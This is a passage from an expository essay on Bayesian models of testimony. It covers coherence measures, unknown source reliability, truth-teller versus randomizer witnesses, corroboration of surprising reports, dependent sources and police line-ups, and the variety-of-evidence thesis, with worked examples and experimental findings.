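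Merricks's reply has a limit, though. His claim that no old belief becomes less likely is true of the twin, who explains away the conflicting evidence, but it isn't true of the stranger. The detective's confidence in the jacket drops from 0.92 to 0.91 when she hears the third report, and so does her confidence in the knife. Her confidence in the two together drops from 0.85 to 0.83. This happens whenever f is lower than d, because the formula for the old beliefs after the new report is

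b × (f + x(1 − f)) / (d + x(1 − d))

She can't avoid the problem by refusing to believe the witness, because hearing him has already lowered her confidence. With a threshold of 0.80, she can still keep her earlier beliefs. With a threshold of 0.84, her beliefs about the jacket and the knife jointly met the threshold before he spoke but no longer do. She must now decide which beliefs to give up, as well as whether to add a new one, and a theory of expansion alone can't handle that.

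The Greenland listener faces a mild version of the same threat. Suppose she is 95% confident in her beliefs about the valley's climate. She gives armadillos a 1 in 1,000 chance, and half of that chance comes from the possibility that her climate beliefs are wrong. If the expert reports armadillos, she shouldn't believe him, but her confidence about the climate should fall to 94%. If a truth-teller reported them, it should fall to 50%. So the more reliable the source of an implausible report, the more it should lower the hearer's confidence in what she already believes, even while she is still right to reject the report.

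### Does coherence decide the matter?

Bovens and Hartmann draw a bolder conclusion from the no-loss rule. If the sources are reliable enough or the information set is large enough, they say, then whether to expand depends largely on whether the new set is more coherent than the old one, and "only marginally by the reliability of the sources". Their argument splits joint confidence into two factors:

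P* = [a0 / (a0 + (1 − a0)xⁿ)] × c

Here c is the ratio they use to compare coherence, and the factor in square brackets is the hearer's confidence if all n sources had reported the same thing. When x is small or n is large, xⁿ is tiny, so this factor is close to 1 and the whole expression is close to c.

With the fixed-threshold rule, the paper's own example refutes the claim. For the three reports about the jacket, the knife and the stranger, the factor in brackets is 0.998 when x is 1/20 and 0.999 when x is 1/26, so joint confidence is almost exactly c in both cases. But the set fails at 1/20 and passes at 1/26 because c itself depends on x, so reliability determines the outcome.

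The part of the claim about large sets also needs a condition. The factor in brackets approaches 1 as n grows if a0 stays fixed, but a0 normally shrinks as the sources report more propositions. Suppose the propositions are unrelated, each has a prior probability of 0.1, and the sources have an error ratio of 1/4. The factor is then 0.14 for two reports and 0.01 for five. It falls towards 0 because each new proposition divides a0 by ten, while each new report divides xⁿ by only four.

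The claim is more plausible under the no-loss rule, which compares two sets, as coherence does. But the sets differ in size, and in 2000 Bovens and Hartmann only conjectured that their coherence ordering would extend to such pairs. Their conclusion depended on this unproved conjecture. In their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, they apply the ordering to sets of any size, with Tweety the penguin as their example, so some of these pairs can be ranked. Their test for determining the ordering from the weights, though, still covers only sets of equal size. Their proof that the more coherent set deserves more confidence also assumes that the two sets have the same size and the same prior joint probability, whereas an expansion always changes the size and nearly always lowers the prior.

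Coherence and the no-loss rule can disagree even when the ranking is clear. Olsson compares two witnesses who both report that a die landed on one with a hundred witnesses, of whom ninety-nine report a one and the last reports "one or two". The larger group's reports overlap less perfectly but deserve more confidence. We can turn this into an expansion by starting with two witnesses who report a one and adding a third who reports "one or two". The first two reports agree completely, so c is 1. The third lowers c at every x between 0 and 1, because if the die landed on two, only the third report would be true. The larger set is therefore less coherent by Bovens and Hartmann's criterion. But joint confidence rises at every x, for example from 0.83 to 0.93 when x is 0.2, because "one or two" follows from "one", so the third report is further evidence. The result is the same for any number of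 witnesses who report a one before the last witness, and however reliable the sources are, short of perfection. For very reliable sources, the factor in brackets is very close to 1, but its slight change still outweighs the even smaller change in coherence.

Bovens and Hartmann's claim holds in many other cases. With sources that are nearly truth-tellers, both c and joint confidence are close to 1 − (a1/a0)x. The no-loss rule and the coherence ranking therefore agree whenever the expansion changes a1/a0. The stranger raises this ratio from 3.3 to 6, so he makes the story less coherent from the viewpoint of a detective with excellent sources, and the no-loss rule excludes him. But with such sources the loss is very small. If x is 1/1,000, including him lowers joint confidence from 0.997 to 0.994, and a drop of about a quarter of a percentage point is too small to justify turning away an almost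 infallible witness. Under the fixed-threshold rule she can believe him, which also fits better with Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 remark that the coherence of the story is "a red herring" when the sources are truth-tellers.

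## When the reliability of the sources is unknown

So far the detective has known exactly how often her witnesses make mistakes, but people who hear testimony rarely know this in real life. They start with a rough idea of how far to trust a source, and may change it when the source says something odd or when other people confirm what the source said.

### Averaging over the possible error ratios

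Bovens and Hartmann took up an extreme case in their 2000 paper. Their hearer has no idea how good her sources are, except that they are better than randomizers and worse than truth-tellers. Bovens and Hartmann treat every combination of p and q with p above q as equally likely, which makes every error ratio between 0 and 1 equally likely too. They then work out joint confidence at each error ratio and take the average:

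average confidence = ∫₀¹ a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + … + anxⁿ) dx

(The double integral used to derive this result lacks a factor of 2, but the result is right.) For the jacket and the knife, with weights of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35, the average is 0.38.

Averaging ignores the fact that the reports are themselves evidence about the witnesses. For a given p, the chance of getting both reports is p² × (0.15 + 0.50x + 0.35x²). This chance is almost seven times as high for randomizers as for truth-tellers, because the story was improbable to begin with and randomizers can give these reports whether or not it is true. The detective should therefore become more suspicious of her witnesses after hearing their reports.

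Conditionalizing on the reports takes care of this. Bovens and Hartmann don't do the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that all the sources have the same p and q, whatever these are. Over the allowed combinations, the average value of pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ is 2/((n + 2)(i + 1)). If we put these averages into Bayes' theorem, the factor 2/(n + 2) cancels and leaves

P* = a0 / (a0 + a1/2 + a2/3 + … + an/(n + 1))

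For the detective this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25 + 0.117), or 0.29. Her confidence is lower than the average of 0.38 because she now thinks the witnesses are probably less reliable than she first assumed. Their testimony raised the error ratio she expects from 0.50 to 0.64.

If the witnesses' reliabilities are unrelated, the calculation is even simpler. Each witness's p averages 2/3 and q averages 1/3. Since each witness makes only one report, these averages can stand in for known values in the original formula. With x = 1/2, joint confidence is 0.31. A hearer with separate sources, each reporting once, can therefore use the model with only her best estimates of p and q.

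When the reliability of the sources is unknown, it matters a great deal whether they share it. Suppose that several sources report the same fact, which has a prior probability of 0.1, and that the threshold for belief is 80%. If their reliabilities are unrelated, each report doubles the odds, and six reports are enough. If they all have the same unknown reliability, n reports multiply the odds by only n + 1, and 35 are needed, because a single flaw, such as a habit of saying yes to everything, could explain all the agreement. Averaging would require ten reports, which is too many in the first case and too few in the second.

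### Truth-teller or randomizer

In the reliability chapter of their book, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) let the hearer learn about her sources from what they report. They had already applied the same idea to scientific tests in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Each source is either fully reliable, so that it affirms a claim exactly when the claim is true, or a randomizer, which affirms the claim with probability *a* whether or not it is true. The hearer doesn't know which kind a source is, but she starts with a probability *r* that it is reliable, which we can call her trust in it.

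A source then affirms a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)a and a false one with probability (1 − r)a. Dividing the second by the first gives the error ratio, so the earlier formulas still determine her confidence in the claim. What the model adds is a second result, her trust in each source that has affirmed the claim:

trust after the reports = P(claim | all the reports) × r / (r + (1 − r)a)

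The fraction is the probability that a source which has affirmed a true claim is reliable and didn't just guess right. It has to be multiplied by the probability that the claim is true, because a reliable source never affirms a false one.

Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.1, sources that each have a 50% chance of being reliable, and randomizers that affirm half the time. The error ratio is 1/3, so each report triples the odds:

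| Agreeing reports | Confidence in the claim | Trust in each source that has reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 (before reporting) |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The first report makes the claim more probable but makes its source seem less reliable. Both can happen because, although the hearer thinks the source was probably guessing, the chance that it wasn't is enough to raise the probability of the claim from 10% to 25%. As other sources agree, it becomes more probable both that the claim is true and that the first source was reliable. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, describes this as agreement "giving back" credibility that one witness had lost. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and rise in people's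 ratings of sources.

However, even if the hearer became certain of the claim, her trust in each source would rise only to 2/3, because a randomizer would have affirmed the claim half the time.

The model assumes that a witness is either infallible or no better than a coin toss, which nobody believes of actual witnesses. Merdes and colleagues defend it as a minimal picture that a hearer can form of a stranger when she knows nothing about how he might make mistakes. Because she doesn't know which kind of witness he is, he is partly reliable from her point of view. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that an unreliable instrument in this model gives completely irrelevant information, and proposes a different account of both reliability and unreliability. The objection matters for testimony too, since a careless witness usually knows something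 relevant.

The model also requires the claim's truth and the source's reliability to be independent before any reports come in. This requirement is normally harmless, but Merdes and colleagues give an exception. If the claim is that people suffer from confirmation bias, its truth would be a reason to trust human sources less.

### When one source makes several reports

The all-or-nothing assumption has its most drastic effect when a source contradicts itself. Suppose a witness affirms the claim in the table and later denies it. A fully reliable source would never do that, so the hearer's trust must fall to zero, however reliable the witness seemed before, and her confidence in the claim must return to 0.10.

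In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's more forgiving model, a source may be right any proportion of the time, from always to never, and the hearer spreads her confidence over these possibilities. A contradiction then suggests a mediocre source rather than a worthless one. Sources in the lower half of the range are wrong more often than right, so their reports count against what they affirm.

This can lead a hearer to treat a source's word as evidence against what it affirms after just one surprising report. Suppose she begins by treating every proportion of true reports as equally likely, so that she expects the source to be right half the time. It then affirms something that she considers only 10% probable. She should now expect it to be right 37% of the time. If it next affirms something unrelated that she considered 50% probable, her confidence in that should fall to 37%. Merdes and colleagues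 find it problematic that the hearer's prior beliefs can determine whether a report supports a claim or undermines it.

They also distinguish two ways of handling a series of reports from one source. The correct way is to consider all the reports together, so their order makes no difference. The easier way is to revise one's confidence and trust after each report and carry only these two numbers forward. Nobody can remember everything a source has said, so something like the easier way seems unavoidable, and simulations of large groups normally use it.

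But it loses information. After the first report, the claim and the source's reliability are no longer independent, because the source can be reliable only if the claim is true. Two separate numbers don't record this connection. For the witness who contradicts himself, the results are:

| Method | Confidence in the claim | Trust in the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports together | 0.10 | 0 |
| Step by step, yes and then no | 0.19 | 0.23 |
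| Step by step, no and then yes | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The hearer who considers the answers one at a time ends up with some trust in a witness who can't be reliable, and how much depends on which answer the witness gave first. As Merdes and colleagues say, it is hard to see such order effects as rational.

Two hearers can reason correctly from the same reports and still end up disagreeing about a claim on which they had agreed. For example, both might start with a trust of 0.50 in a source, while the first gives a claim about vaccines a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. When the source affirms the claim, the first hearer's trust rises to 0.64 and the second's falls to 0.17. If the source then affirms an unrelated claim to which both had given a probability of 0.5, the first should raise that probability to 0.82 and the second to 0.58.

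A hearer can learn how reliable a source is by checking its reports against known outcomes. We know how reliable pregnancy tests are because people eventually find out who was pregnant. Without such checks, a hearer can judge a source only by beliefs that may themselves be wrong, and Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves this problem.

### Too odd not to be true

In all these examples, surprising claims start at a disadvantage. Yet people often find agreement between witnesses more convincing when the claim is surprising. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. When several independent witnesses give the same report, it can deserve more confidence if it was less plausible at first.

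Hartmann and Sprenger (2010), in a survey of Bayesian epistemology, illustrate this with a police line-up in which several witnesses all pick Number 1. Most people would be more convinced if there were 100 suspects than if there were two, since witnesses who were guessing would be unlikely to all pick the same person out of 100. But the more suspects there are, the less likely it was beforehand that Number 1 did it.

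The reliable-or-randomizer model can weigh these effects against each other. Let there be k equally likely suspects, one of them guilty, and let an unreliable witness pick one at random. If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, the probability that Number 1 is guilty is as follows:

| Suspects | One witness picks Number 1 | Two witnesses pick Number 1 | Two witnesses say yes to "Was it Number 1?" |
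|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

In a line-up of k people, the odds that Number 1 is guilty start at 1 to k − 1, and each witness who picks him multiplies them by k + 1. After one witness, the odds are k + 1 to k − 1, so the probability of his guilt falls towards 50% as the line-up grows. A second witness multiplies the odds by k + 1 again, which makes his guilt almost certain when the line-up is large.

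The last column shows what happens when the police instead ask each witness whether it was Number 1, and a witness who is guessing says yes half the time. Two false witnesses can then easily agree, however many other suspects there are. The initial improbability of Number 1's guilt now only counts against it. With 100 suspects, Number 1 has only an 8% chance of being guilty even after two witnesses say yes. Detectives can get stronger evidence from agreement by letting witnesses choose among the suspects.

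The same distinction explains when a surprising claim should lower the hearer's trust in its source. In this model, a single report lowers trust exactly when the claim's prior probability is below a, the chance that a randomizer would affirm it. McGrew observes that a witness who reports the result of a fair lottery loses no credibility, although the result was very improbable, because it was improbable only in being so specific. Likewise, a guesser in the line-up picks Number 1 with probability 1/k, which is also the prior probability that Number 1 is guilty, so trust in a single witness stays at 0.50 for any k. If two witnesses agree, trust in each rises to 0.60 with two suspects, 0.85 with ten and 0.98 with 100.

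In *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, Schubert and Olsson (2012) generally assume that the probability of an unreliable witness naming someone equals the prior probability that the person is guilty. They accept that this "obviously does not hold in general" and justify it with the example of an unbiased witness facing equally likely suspects. The assumption is much less natural when the suspects are not equally likely. If the butler has a 90% prior probability of being guilty, a witness who is guessing has no particular reason to name him 90% of the time. And if one man in the line-up looks like a stereotypical criminal, witnesses who are guessing may well agree on him.

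### Cohen's claim about corroboration

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen suggested that agreement between witnesses is worth more when the information they agree on is less probable. Olsson (2002), in *Corroborating Testimony, Probability and Surprise*, interpreted this as two claims. The first is that the less probable the information was beforehand, the more confident we may be that it is true. The second is that the less probable it was, the more strongly the witnesses corroborate it.

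Olsson argued that neither statement holds in general. In the most straightforward case, a lower prior leads to a lower posterior, just as it does when the hearer knows her sources' error ratio and that ratio stays the same. He did find "a grain of truth" in Cohen's view, because something similar holds in special circumstances where the agreement is itself surprising. He used Paul Horwich's probabilistic analysis of surprise to explain what makes agreement surprising.

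In their reply, *Too odd (not) to be true?*, Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002) doubted that Cohen meant anything like these two statements. They added that Olsson's model breaks the usual condition of independence, which Cohen took his witnesses to meet. In their view, the statement about confidence contains much more than a grain of truth, whether one describes the witnesses as Olsson does or as Cohen does.

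We can see how much the kind of witness matters by comparing two pairs. In one, each witness separately has a 10% chance of being reliable, so there is a 1% chance that both are. In the other, there is a 1% chance that both are reliable and a 99% chance that both are guessing. The second pair isn't independent, because even if we know whether Number 1 is guilty, one witness's report tells us something about whether the other is guessing. If both witnesses in a pair pick Number 1, the probability of his guilt is:

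| Suspects | Separate reliability | Shared reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

In both columns, confidence falls until there are eleven suspects and then rises. Cohen's statement about confidence, as Olsson reads it, is therefore false for small line-ups and true for large ones. For separate witnesses with a chance r of being reliable, the turning point is at 1 + 1/r suspects. It was at three for the 50% witnesses in the earlier table, which is why the statement seemed to hold almost without exception there. How much truth there is in the statement depends largely on how far we trust the witnesses.

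On the second statement, Bovens and colleagues replied that Olsson's argument depends on how he measures corroboration. Suppose that two witnesses with a known error ratio of 1/3 agree. Their agreement multiplies the odds of the claim by nine, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 and a probability of 0.01 to 0.083. If corroboration is the increase in probability, it is much weaker for the less probable claim (0.07 against 0.40). If it is the ratio of the new probability to the old, it is much stronger for that claim (8.3 against 1.8). If it is the factor by which the odds grow, it is the same for both.

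Olsson (2002), in *Corroborating Testimony and Ignorance*, granted that the reply had significantly improved his model and answered some further questions, but he maintained that it failed to defend Cohen. The disagreement is partly about what Cohen meant, which no calculation can settle. The line-up example does seem to vindicate the intuition behind Cohen's view, provided that false witnesses would have spread their answers over different people.

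### Coherence as a sign of reliability

When witnesses pick the same person from a large line-up, their agreement raises the probability that they are reliable as well as the probability that their reports are true. Bovens and Hartmann, and also Olsson, had proved that no measure of coherence always tracks the probability that reports are true. Olsson and Stefan Schubert built on the line-up result to suggest that coherence may instead track the reliability of the witnesses.

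Schubert (2011), in *Coherence and Reliability*, calls a measure of coherence "reliability-conducive" if greater coherence among the reports, by that measure, always means a higher probability that a witness who made one of them is reliable. Of the measures he tested in several kinds of witness case, only Shogenji's was reliability-conducive in all of them.

For two witnesses it is easy to see why. Assume, as Schubert and Olsson do, that reliable witnesses report the truth and that an unreliable one makes a given report with a probability equal to its prior. Let S be the Shogenji measure of the two reports. Bayes' theorem then gives

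trust in each witness = (r²S + r(1 − r)) / (r²S + 1 − r²)

This formula depends only on the initial trust r and on S. If S is 1, as it is for unrelated reports, trust stays at r. A higher S raises trust and a lower S reduces it.

In the Tokyo search, S was 8.3 for the narrow pair of reports, 2.5 for the base pair and 1.6 for the broad pair. If trust in the witnesses starts at 0.50, it rises to 0.82, 0.64 and 0.57 respectively. Bovens and Hartmann's criterion couldn't rank the base and broad pairs, but the police should trust the witnesses more if they give the base pair.

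More coherent reports can be a better sign that the witnesses are reliable and still be less likely to be true. If the police start with a trust of 0.20, their trust should rise to 0.25 for the base witnesses, whose reports are more coherent, and to 0.22 for the broad ones. But they should be 31% confident that both base reports are true and 37% confident that both broad reports are. The broad reports cover more of the city, so unreliable witnesses are more likely to get them right by luck.

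Even the link with reliability has limits. Schubert proved that no measure of coherence, including Shogenji's, is reliability-conducive in the most general kind of witness case. The link fails, for example, in the reliable-or-randomizer case when randomizers affirm half the time. Two agreeing reports of a claim with a prior of 0.1 then have an S of 10, yet they lower trust from 0.50 to 0.33. Two agreeing reports of a claim with a prior of 0.9 have an S of only 1.1, yet they raise trust to 0.66. The more coherent reports lower trust because a randomizer is more likely than a reliable witness to affirm the improbable claim.

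Schubert nevertheless thinks that coherence is much more closely connected to reliability than to truth, and that courts are right to use it when they decide which witnesses to believe. This is reasonable when false witnesses could have told many different stories, but riskier when rumour or a leading question has already suggested the same story to them.

Schubert and Olsson raise a further difficulty about witnesses who vouch for other witnesses. Suppose that two people say Jones did it, a third says that the first is reliable, and a fourth says that the second is. These four statements seem to support one another. But before anyone has spoken, Jones's guilt has no bearing on whether the first two witnesses are reliable, so measures of support based only on prior probabilities treat his guilt and their reliability as unrelated.

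Jones's guilt supports the reliability of the first two witnesses only when we take into account that both have named him. If he is one of ten equally likely suspects and each witness starts with a 0.50 probability of being reliable, the probability that both are reliable is 0.25 before they testify, and learning that he is guilty would not change it. After both have named him, the probability is 0.77, and learning that he is guilty would raise it to 0.83.

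Schubert and Olsson conclude that the coherence of such statements depends on who has reported what, as well as on their content. This is awkward for coherentists like the early BonJour, who held that people normally have beliefs about the reliability of their own perceptions and that these help to justify their other beliefs. A person would already need a good grasp of how reliable she is to judge how coherent her beliefs are, and she can't get that from the beliefs themselves.

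### How people judge a source by its claims

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people let claims and sources affect each other in this way. In one experiment, 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing various claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then learned who had made each claim and rated it again. For example, some people read that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read that having lots to drink is. The claim came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

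In a companion experiment, 131 people rated how reliable Michael and the other speakers were, before and after reading what they had said. Collins and colleagues then repeated both experiments with 79 people each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The average changes were:

| Change in rating | First experiments | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after a reliable source makes it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
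| Claim, after an unreliable source makes it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Source, after making an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after making an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Both models predict most of these results. People believed reliable sources more, and thought better of sources who made expected claims. The evidence that surprising claims lower people's opinion of a source is weaker. The effect was large in the first sample, but the estimate in the second was so small and uncertain that Collins and colleagues couldn't tell whether there was an effect.

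Of the models, only Olsson and Angere's allows an unreliable source's testimony to count as evidence against what the source claims. Unreliable sources made claims less convincing in both samples, so Collins and colleagues think the results fit that model better.

Another explanation is possible. People first saw each claim without a source, and they may have assumed that a statement in a university questionnaire came from someone sensible. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then make them believe it less, even if they considered him no less reliable than a randomizer. Telling people before the first rating that each claim came from a random source, such as a sentence drawn from a hat, would help to separate the two explanations.

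The experiments also don't test McGrew's distinction between odd claims and merely specific ones. Two of the unexpected claims, Valium for a cough and a prestigious nightclub in Des Moines, are odd. The experiments don't show whether people also think less of someone who correctly reads out a winning lottery number, which is specific but not odd.

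## When the sources are not independent

Six newcomers could convince a hearer that there are armadillos in Greenland, but only if each responded to the animals and nothing else. Real witnesses talk to one another, read the same newspapers and learn from the same teachers. A hearer who overlooks this can become almost certain of something she has very little evidence for.

### How independence fails

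In the network for the jacket and the knife, each report has only one arrow into it, from the fact it reports. Each kind of dependence adds another arrow.

If one newspaper reprints another's story, the network needs an arrow from the first report to the second. Someone who has read the original already knows what the copy will contain, so the copy gives her no further evidence.

When witnesses confer and influence each other, the detective can add a node to the Bayesian network for the story they agreed on, with an arrow from it to each report. The network can't show their mutual influence with arrows in both directions, because following its arrows must never lead back to the starting node.

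Sources can also depend on one another without any contact. In Bovens and Hartmann's murder case, a witness who saw only the butler's jacket might guess and report that the weapon was a kitchen knife. An arrow from the jacket to the report of the knife then replaces the arrow from the knife, because the report is direct evidence only of the jacket. Suppose he reports a knife with probability 0.8 if there was a jacket and 0.04 if there wasn't, whatever the weapon was. After both reports, the detective should be more than 99% confident of the jacket, but only 37% confident of the jacket and the knife together. If he had seen the weapon, she should be 85% confident of both.

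Finally, sources may share a method, training or a bias. The network then needs a node for what they share, with an arrow to each source's reliability. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) treats a shared background as a weaker form of dependence than direct communication, because people who went to the same school can still differ in how well they use what they learned there.

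### Five reports or one

Even a small chance of copying can undo most of what agreement achieves. Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.01 and sources that report it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.16 if it is false. Five independent reports make it 97% probable. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that all the reports repeat a single source. The probability of getting all five is then

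- 0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.375 if the claim is true
- 0.9 × 0.16⁵ + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.0161 if the claim is false

The reports therefore multiply the odds by about 23, where independent reports would have multiplied them by 3,125. The hearer should be only 19% confident. More reports make things worse:

| Number of reports | Confidence if surely independent | Confidence with a one in ten chance of copying | Probability that they are copies |
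|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Extra reports stop helping because the chance that everyone reports a false claim can't fall below 0.1 × 0.16, the chance that one source was mistaken and all the others copied it. However many people agree, their reports can't multiply the claim's odds by more than 50, so the hearer can never be more than 34% confident.

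The hearer's confidence falls after three reports because these sources miss a fifth of all truths. Ten independent sources would all report a true claim only 11% of the time, while ten copies always agree. Agreement among many reports is therefore evidence of copying, and her confidence ends up back at its level after a single report. If the sources had the same error ratio but never missed a truth, her confidence would level off near 34% instead of falling.

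It would help her if only four of the five sources had reported the claim and the other had kept silent, because she could then rule out copying. Her confidence in the claim should then be 60%. When all five report it, she can be 80% confident only if the chance of copying is below about 1 in 220. Few people who hear the same story from five acquaintances can be that sure they didn't all get it from one place.

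### When unanimity is suspicious

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same rise and fall where no witness copies another. In its main example, several witnesses separately view a police line-up of six people, one of whom is the suspect. The error rates come from experiments in which people watched a staged crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% picked him out. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody, and Gunn and colleagues divided this by six to get a 13.3% chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect.

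They then add a small chance, c, that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, they assume, each witness has a 90% chance of picking him whether or not he is guilty. If he is initially 50% likely to be guilty and all n witnesses pick him, the probability of his guilt is

[(1 − c) × 0.52ⁿ + c × 0.9ⁿ] / [(1 − c) × (0.52ⁿ + 0.133ⁿ) + 2c × 0.9ⁿ]

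which gives these results:

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | No bias possible | 1 line-up in 10,000 biased | 1 line-up in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased, the probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Gunn and colleagues suspect that real line-ups are biased more often than that.

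Some disagreement among the witnesses can therefore strengthen the case against the suspect. With ten witnesses and a 1% chance of bias, he is 59% likely to be guilty if all ten pick him, 82% if nine do and 97% if eight do. Gunn and colleagues use this effect to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if every judge of the Sanhedrin (23 in an ordinary capital case) found him guilty. The comparison is loose, since judges at one trial hear the same evidence and might well agree even without any bias.

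The fall in confidence depends on assuming that a biased line-up produces agreement more easily than a fair one. If witnesses at a biased line-up picked the suspect less than 52% of the time, a long run of agreement would be evidence that the line-up was fair, and confidence would eventually approach certainty. Confidence would also recover if witnesses at a biased line-up were slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, though that could take a great many witnesses. The model also assumes that the line-up is biased for every witness or for none, but the police might run it properly for some witnesses and badly for others.

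### Is varied evidence always better?

These results seem to support the principle that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and scientists rely on it when they ask another laboratory to check a result. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it.

A second positive result can support a hypothesis more when it comes from the same instrument as the first than when it comes from a new one. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and is otherwise a randomizer that gives a positive result 20% of the time. The hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5 and predicts an effect that occurs with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive results from separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.77, but two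 from the same instrument raise it to 0.80.

The single instrument does better because the repetition says more about its quality. A randomizer would give two positive results in a row only 4% of the time, so trust in the instrument rises from 0.20 to 0.76. With two instruments, trust in each rises only to 0.46. In general, if r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a randomizer gives a positive result, the separate instruments are better exactly when

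(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

The exceptions therefore require instruments that are more likely to be randomizers than not.

Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that faulty sources rarely behave like this. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Other physicists suspected a hidden fault, and rerunning the same equipment would not have reassured them because the fault would have produced the same result. The official explanation was a defect in the detector. Likewise, a witness who mistook the gardener for the butler will name the butler every time the detective asks.

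Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source has a fixed bias, either always towards yes or always towards no. A second report from the same source then adds nothing. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, confidence would stay at 0.65 after the same instrument repeated its report, compared with 0.77 after reports from two separate instruments. On this assumption, two fully independent sources are always better than one source consulted twice.

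This seems the better model for honest mistakes, but the randomizer model is somewhat useful for invented stories. Someone who makes up an answer may give a different one when asked again, so a detective who repeats her questions can learn something from whether the answers match. How much she learns depends on how easily a liar could remember what he said.

Claveau again found exceptions when he let sources share some but not all of their possible faults. Slightly more independence could reduce the support for a hypothesis, but only if each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. He suggested that the thesis might rest on the assumption that sources are more likely to be reliable than this.

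Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that this defence fails when sources can report on different consequences of the hypothesis. We can turn their example into a detective story. A suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. Each of two clues would be present with probability 0.33 if he is guilty and 0.01 if he is innocent. An informant has a 75% chance of being reliable, and if he isn't, there is a 33% chance that he says yes to everything and a 67% chance that he says no to everything. After he reports one clue, the suspect is 79% likely to be guilty. A second report changes this as follows:

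| Who makes the second report | The same clue | The other clue |
|---|---|---|
| The same informant | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| A new informant | 0.94 | 0.93 |

When the same informant reports the other clue, the suspect becomes less likely to be guilty, although each clue points to his guilt. Even a guilty man would leave both clues only 11% of the time, so the detective should suspect that the informant says yes to everything. The probability of that rises from 8% at the start to 67%. In this example, finding another informant matters much more than finding another clue.

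Claveau and Grenier also varied how far sources shared their faults and how closely the consequences they reported on were connected. More variety usually gave more support, but they found exceptions even among sources that were very probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best a useful rule of thumb. Osimani and Landes stress in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the value of agreeing results depends on how one models an unreliable source. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, they extend their complaint about the randomizer to Claveau's model, because reports from a source with a fixed bias are also completely irrelevant to the truth.

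### Whether people allow for dependence

Madsen and colleagues tested how people react when experts share a background in two online experiments in 2020, each with 100 participants. In one scenario, participants learned that the UK stock market crashes in about 5% of six-month periods. They read statements, one at a time, from three economists who were each completely certain that it would crash within six months. In the other scenario, three biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already considered likely. After each statement, participants rated the probability of the prediction and the reliability of every expert they had heard from.

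The reliable-or-randomizer model predicts that trust in the first economist will fall and then recover, and the ratings followed this pattern in both experiments. Participants trusted the first economist less after his prediction, even as they became more confident of a crash, and trusted him more once the others agreed. By the end they rated all three economists about equally, so they had revised their opinion of the first. Trust in the biologists rose slightly.

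In the first experiment, participants then learned that all the experts in a scenario had attended the same school, which had either an excellent or a poor reputation. Learning that the school had a poor reputation lowered their confidence in the prediction and their trust in the experts. We can learn little about dependence from this result, because a bad education is a reason to doubt even a single expert.

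The second experiment dealt with this problem by leaving the school's quality open. Some participants learned that the experts had attended the same school, and others that they had attended different ones. Confidence and trust fell among those who heard about a shared school, with no sign of a fall among the others. People therefore seem to recognize that a shared background is itself a reason for doubt. Madsen and colleagues tested only the direction of these changes, so participants may still have adjusted too little or too much for dependence. The question also began by reminding them about the school, a reminder people rarely get when they hear several experts on the news.

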